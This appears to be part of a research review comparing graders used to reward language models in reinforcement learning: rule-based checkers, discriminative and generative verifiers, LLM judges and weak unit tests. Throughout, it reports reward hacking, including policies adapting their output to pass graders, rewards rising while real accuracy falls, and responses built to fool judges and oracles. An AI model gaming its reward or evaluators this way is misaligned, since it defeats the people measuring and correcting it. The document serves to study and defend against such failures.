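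### A verifier that gives its verdict directly

The discriminative verifier xVerify-3B accepted fewer than 1% of the responses without an answer. Huang and colleagues used it as the second grader in another DeepScaleR run, and the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward throughout. Accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 21.7% at step 550, about 100 steps after the point where the run with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B went wrong. They report no other benchmark scores for this run. The untuned hybrid scored 20.4%, a difference of less than half a question, so the comparison shows only that the two did about equally well.

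Huang and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. A generative verifier writes reasoning before its verdict, and text in the response can steer that reasoning. A discriminative verifier is trained only to separate correct from incorrect answers, which may teach it to ignore superficial features.

The training data could matter as much as the design. Chen and colleagues trained xVerify on 43,204 examples drawn from 15 models and 17 datasets, and reworded the final answers using more than 1,000 patterns. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B was trained on half as many examples, all based on one model's responses to 1,000 questions. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the smallest xVerify model, with 0.5 billion parameters, resisted the test responses just as well. Separating the effects of design and data would require training a generative and a discriminative verifier on the same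 examples.

Huang and colleagues advise developers to use rules where they have high precision and recall, to add a model where the rules miss too many correct answers, and to prefer a discriminative model for that role. The first two recommendations follow from their comparisons on three datasets. One training run and the test with responses that contain no answer support the third.

### Gains and costs in other studies

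The next table compares how different graders affect the policy's score, in percentage points. The first three rows are for mathematics and the last two are for programming.

| Source of the reward | Compared with | Difference | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, then R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Math-Verify | +2.3 | Huang and colleagues |
| Rules, then TinyV | Rules | +2.6 to +2.8 | Gupta and Joshi |
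| xVerify | Math-Verify | +0.8 | Gupta and Joshi |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge | Running the tests | −2.9 | Plesner and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B as judge | Running the tests | −19.6 | Plesner and colleagues |

Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV, the small judge from Xu and colleagues, adds 6% to the time per training step, compared with 25.7% for the hybrid with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Both judges have about 1.5 billion parameters, but R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B generates long reasoning before each verdict, which probably explains some of the difference. With either judge, the added time should fall as the policy improves and the rules reject fewer answers.

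The gain from TinyV is uncertain, because letting it overturn rejections lowered accuracy for three of the four models in Cai and colleagues' runs. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has reported TinyV's false-positive rate. If TinyV accepts many wrong answers from some policies and few from others, both the gain and the drops in accuracy could be real.

The gain from xVerify is surprisingly small. On the VAR test set, Math-Verify was right on 66% of items and the xVerify models on about 97%. Much of that difference comes from classification and other non-mathematical questions, which Math-Verify can't handle. On mathematics alone, Math-Verify scored 87% and the xVerify models 95% to 96%.

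Training can narrow the gap further because a policy adapts to its grader. Gupta and Joshi report that policies learned to box their answers so that Math-Verify would accept them. Once a policy writes answers in the expected form, a more flexible grader has fewer mistakes to correct. But this adaptation doesn't prevent every false negative. The reference may contain a binomial coefficient or the equivalent product, and a policy without access to the reference can't reliably choose the form that the rules accept. A flexible grader should therefore help most on questions with complicated or varied answers.

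Plesner and colleagues tested model graders on a task where running code could verify the grades. They trained Qwen3 8B on the MBPP programming problems, using a judge that read each program and its tests and predicted which tests would pass. They scored the trained models by running the tests. Qwen3 8B peaked at 90.0% when trained on real test results instead of the judge's predictions.

With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the policy peaked at 87.1% and finished at 86.9%. With Qwen3-4B, it peaked at 70.4% after only 39 steps and finished at 65.2%, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Huang and colleagues saw a similar divergence, but Plesner and colleagues didn't identify what, if anything, the policy was exploiting. They caution that the judge scored training problems while the tests scored separate validation problems, so the two curves aren't directly comparable.

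Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results on their own policy's programs. The smaller judge had lower precision, but precision also falls when a policy gets worse, so low precision can be a result of failed training as well as a cause. The smaller judge did more damage than randomly reversing the test results for 40% of groups, which left Qwen3 8B at 80.6%. With recall above 90%, the smaller judge would have a J as low as in that experiment only if it accepted over 70% of wrong results. If it accepted fewer, its errors must have been systematic.

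Gupta and Joshi say that Plesner and colleagues advise developers to put precision first. Plesner and colleagues don't recommend this in the current version of their paper, where they say that their experiments can't settle whether precision or recall matters more.

### Five graders and a puzzle about J

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, with five different graders: Math-Verify and four LLM judges with VerifyBench accuracies between 61% and 95%. They tested the trained policies on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and Minerva Math.

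The two most accurate judges, gpt-oss-20b (94.8%) and Qwen3-4B (92.0%), clearly improved the policy. According to Gupta and Joshi, the less accurate Qwen3-1.7B (81.1%) and Llama-3.2-3B (61.0%) left it worse than before training. Yan and colleagues conclude that VerifyBench scores are a useful guide to choosing a grader for training.

The direction of the result makes sense, but random errors alone can't easily explain the harm from using Qwen3-1.7B as the grader. Half of the responses in VerifyBench are correct, so the model's accuracy of 81.1% there means a J of 0.62, which should still give steady learning. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 20% of their rewards at random, J was 0.60 and the policy lost less than one point.

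One explanation is that J was lower on the responses the policy wrote. Qwen3-1.7B was right on only 51.5% of VerifyBench-Hard, and DeepMath problems may produce more responses like the ones in that benchmark. The other explanation is that the grader's errors were systematic and the policy learned to exploit them. Recording J on the policy's own responses during the run would show which explanation is right.

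Yan and colleagues used four judges in training. Three of them and the policy come from two developers, Alibaba and OpenAI, and judges from one family tend to share mistakes. With only four judges, it is also hard to separate VerifyBench accuracy from other differences between them, such as model size and how well they follow the prompt.

### Weak tests that did little harm

Zhang studied the effect of training with rewards from tests that are too easy to pass. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and MBPP+ later added about 105 more. Zhang trained one set of policies on the original tests and another on the added tests alone, keeping the problems, random seeds and compute the same. Before starting, Zhang registered the main hypothesis and the largest acceptable loss, 1.5 points.

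In the main experiment, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps on 250 problems, with five seeds for each set of tests. Zhang then used the stricter tests to score all the policies on 128 other MBPP problems and 164 HumanEval+ problems.

| | Original tests compared with added tests |
|---|---|
| Reward during training | 8.37 points higher |
| Accuracy on new problems | 0.20 points lower (90% interval: 0.74 lower to 0.42 higher) |

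From the first steps of training, the original tests gave more reward for programs of similar quality, so the higher training reward doesn't mean that the policies learned to exploit the tests' weaknesses. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, which is no clear increase.

Training improved accuracy on new problems by only about two points, whichever tests supplied the reward. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss from weak tests is 0.75 points, which is well inside Zhang's limit but more than a third of that improvement. The experiment therefore rules out a large absolute loss, but it doesn't show that weak tests would be harmless in a run that taught the policy much more.

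The stricter tests also made errors. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests and failed the added ones, using written rules that a person had approved. Only 47.6% were actually wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. In the other cases, the added tests rejected correct code, used invalid inputs, required an unstated convention or ran into a time limit. The comparison was therefore between tests that accept some wrong programs and tests that reject some correct ones.

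Several findings help explain why the false positives did so little damage. The untrained models already wrote most of the same kinds of wrong program, so training introduced few new kinds. The wrong programs also shared no common trick, unlike the responses in Egashira and colleagues' keyword experiments. On the problem with the most persistent false positives, all 55 wrong programs that Zhang examined were different. A program that passes three tests may also be mostly right, in which case rewarding it still teaches the model something useful.

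False positives could still have done some harm. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was wrong, so GRPO reinforced only wrong programs. When a group's accepted programs included both correct and wrong ones, all of them got the same reward, so GRPO did not favor the correct ones.

Zhang repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B. The upper bound on the loss stayed below 1.5 points for both. Doubling training to 800 steps did not make false positives more common in either family, although the Llama experiment would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

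Before training, a check that took little compute also predicted which problems would produce false positives. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the added ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives in training. Among problems that the check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% elsewhere. Fixing the tests for 18 of the 250 problems would remove about half of the false positives. For some of those 18, the added tests need fixing rather than the original ones.

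### How well accuracy on a fixed test predicts training

Accuracy on a fixed test helps predict which graders will train better policies when the graders differ widely in accuracy. Yan and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues both found that more capable judges trained better policies. Test accuracy predicts much less among graders that are all fairly accurate. In the DeepScaleR runs, the three second graders rank differently by recall than by training result, and xVerify's large lead over Math-Verify led to a difference of less than one point in training results.

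A grader's accuracy depends on who wrote the answers. Zhang had DeepSeek-V4-Pro read programs without running them and rate how likely they were to be correct. When a small trained policy had written the programs, the judge rated a truly correct one above a false positive about 89% of the time. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written the programs itself, it did so 62% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The two sets contained different items, so authorship may not explain the whole difference. But a judge that performs well on a weak policy's answers could become less reliable as that policy improves.

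Gupta and Joshi report a similar decline for a grader without references, which rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. They note that this decline is still a hypothesis for graders with references.

Another reason for caution is that the studies cover a narrow range of models, and a grader that is safe with one family of policies may not be safe with another. Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used policies above 32 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues trained only Qwen policies, and their second graders were mostly Qwen models too. In one study in the survey, Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after training on examples of it, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

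Most comparisons also rest on one run per grader. Developers hope to gain about two or three points from a better grader, but El Mansouri and colleagues' results suggest that repeated runs of the same method can differ by more than that. Zhang is an exception, using five seeds per group and getting an interval just over one point wide. This was practical because the models were small. Based on the compute Huang and colleagues report, five runs for each of two graders would take about a month on 32 H100s.

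### A proposed reporting protocol

Gupta and Joshi propose a list of what future studies should report. The table gives the items that apply to graders with a reference.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Grader | Name, version, extraction settings and coverage; the length limit on its output; the grader used for the final evaluation, if different |
| Grader errors | Both error rates, or J with an interval, on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training; the type of error; the share of invalid responses; for model graders, results on responses designed to fool them |
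| Training | Oracle reward beside the training reward; best and final checkpoints; accuracy with one and with several attempts; repeated runs |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparisons with random rewards and format rewards; benchmarks newer than the model; results by problem and category |
| Data | A check of the references; published verdicts and code |

Measuring the grader's errors at the start and end of the run is probably the most useful addition. If the policy has learned to regularly produce a response that fools the grader, even a small labelled sample from the end will contain it. With 100 correct and 100 wrong responses, and error rates of 10% and 2%, the margin of error on J would be about six or seven points, which is too wide to rank two good graders but narrow enough to detect a collapse in J.

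The training studies meet different items on this list. Huang and colleagues tracked an oracle reward and tested their graders on responses without an answer, but they used one model family and reported most scores only for the best checkpoint. Plesner and colleagues reported best and final scores and measured their judges' precision and recall throughout training, but ran each judge once. Zhang used three model families and repeated runs.

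The oracle reward also needs checking. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the oracle, but another language model can make some of the same mistakes as the grader used in training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of open-ended tasks in which policies trained with reasoning judges also learned to fool the stronger judge used as the standard. When that happens, the training and oracle rewards rise together, and only a person or an exact program can detect the problem.
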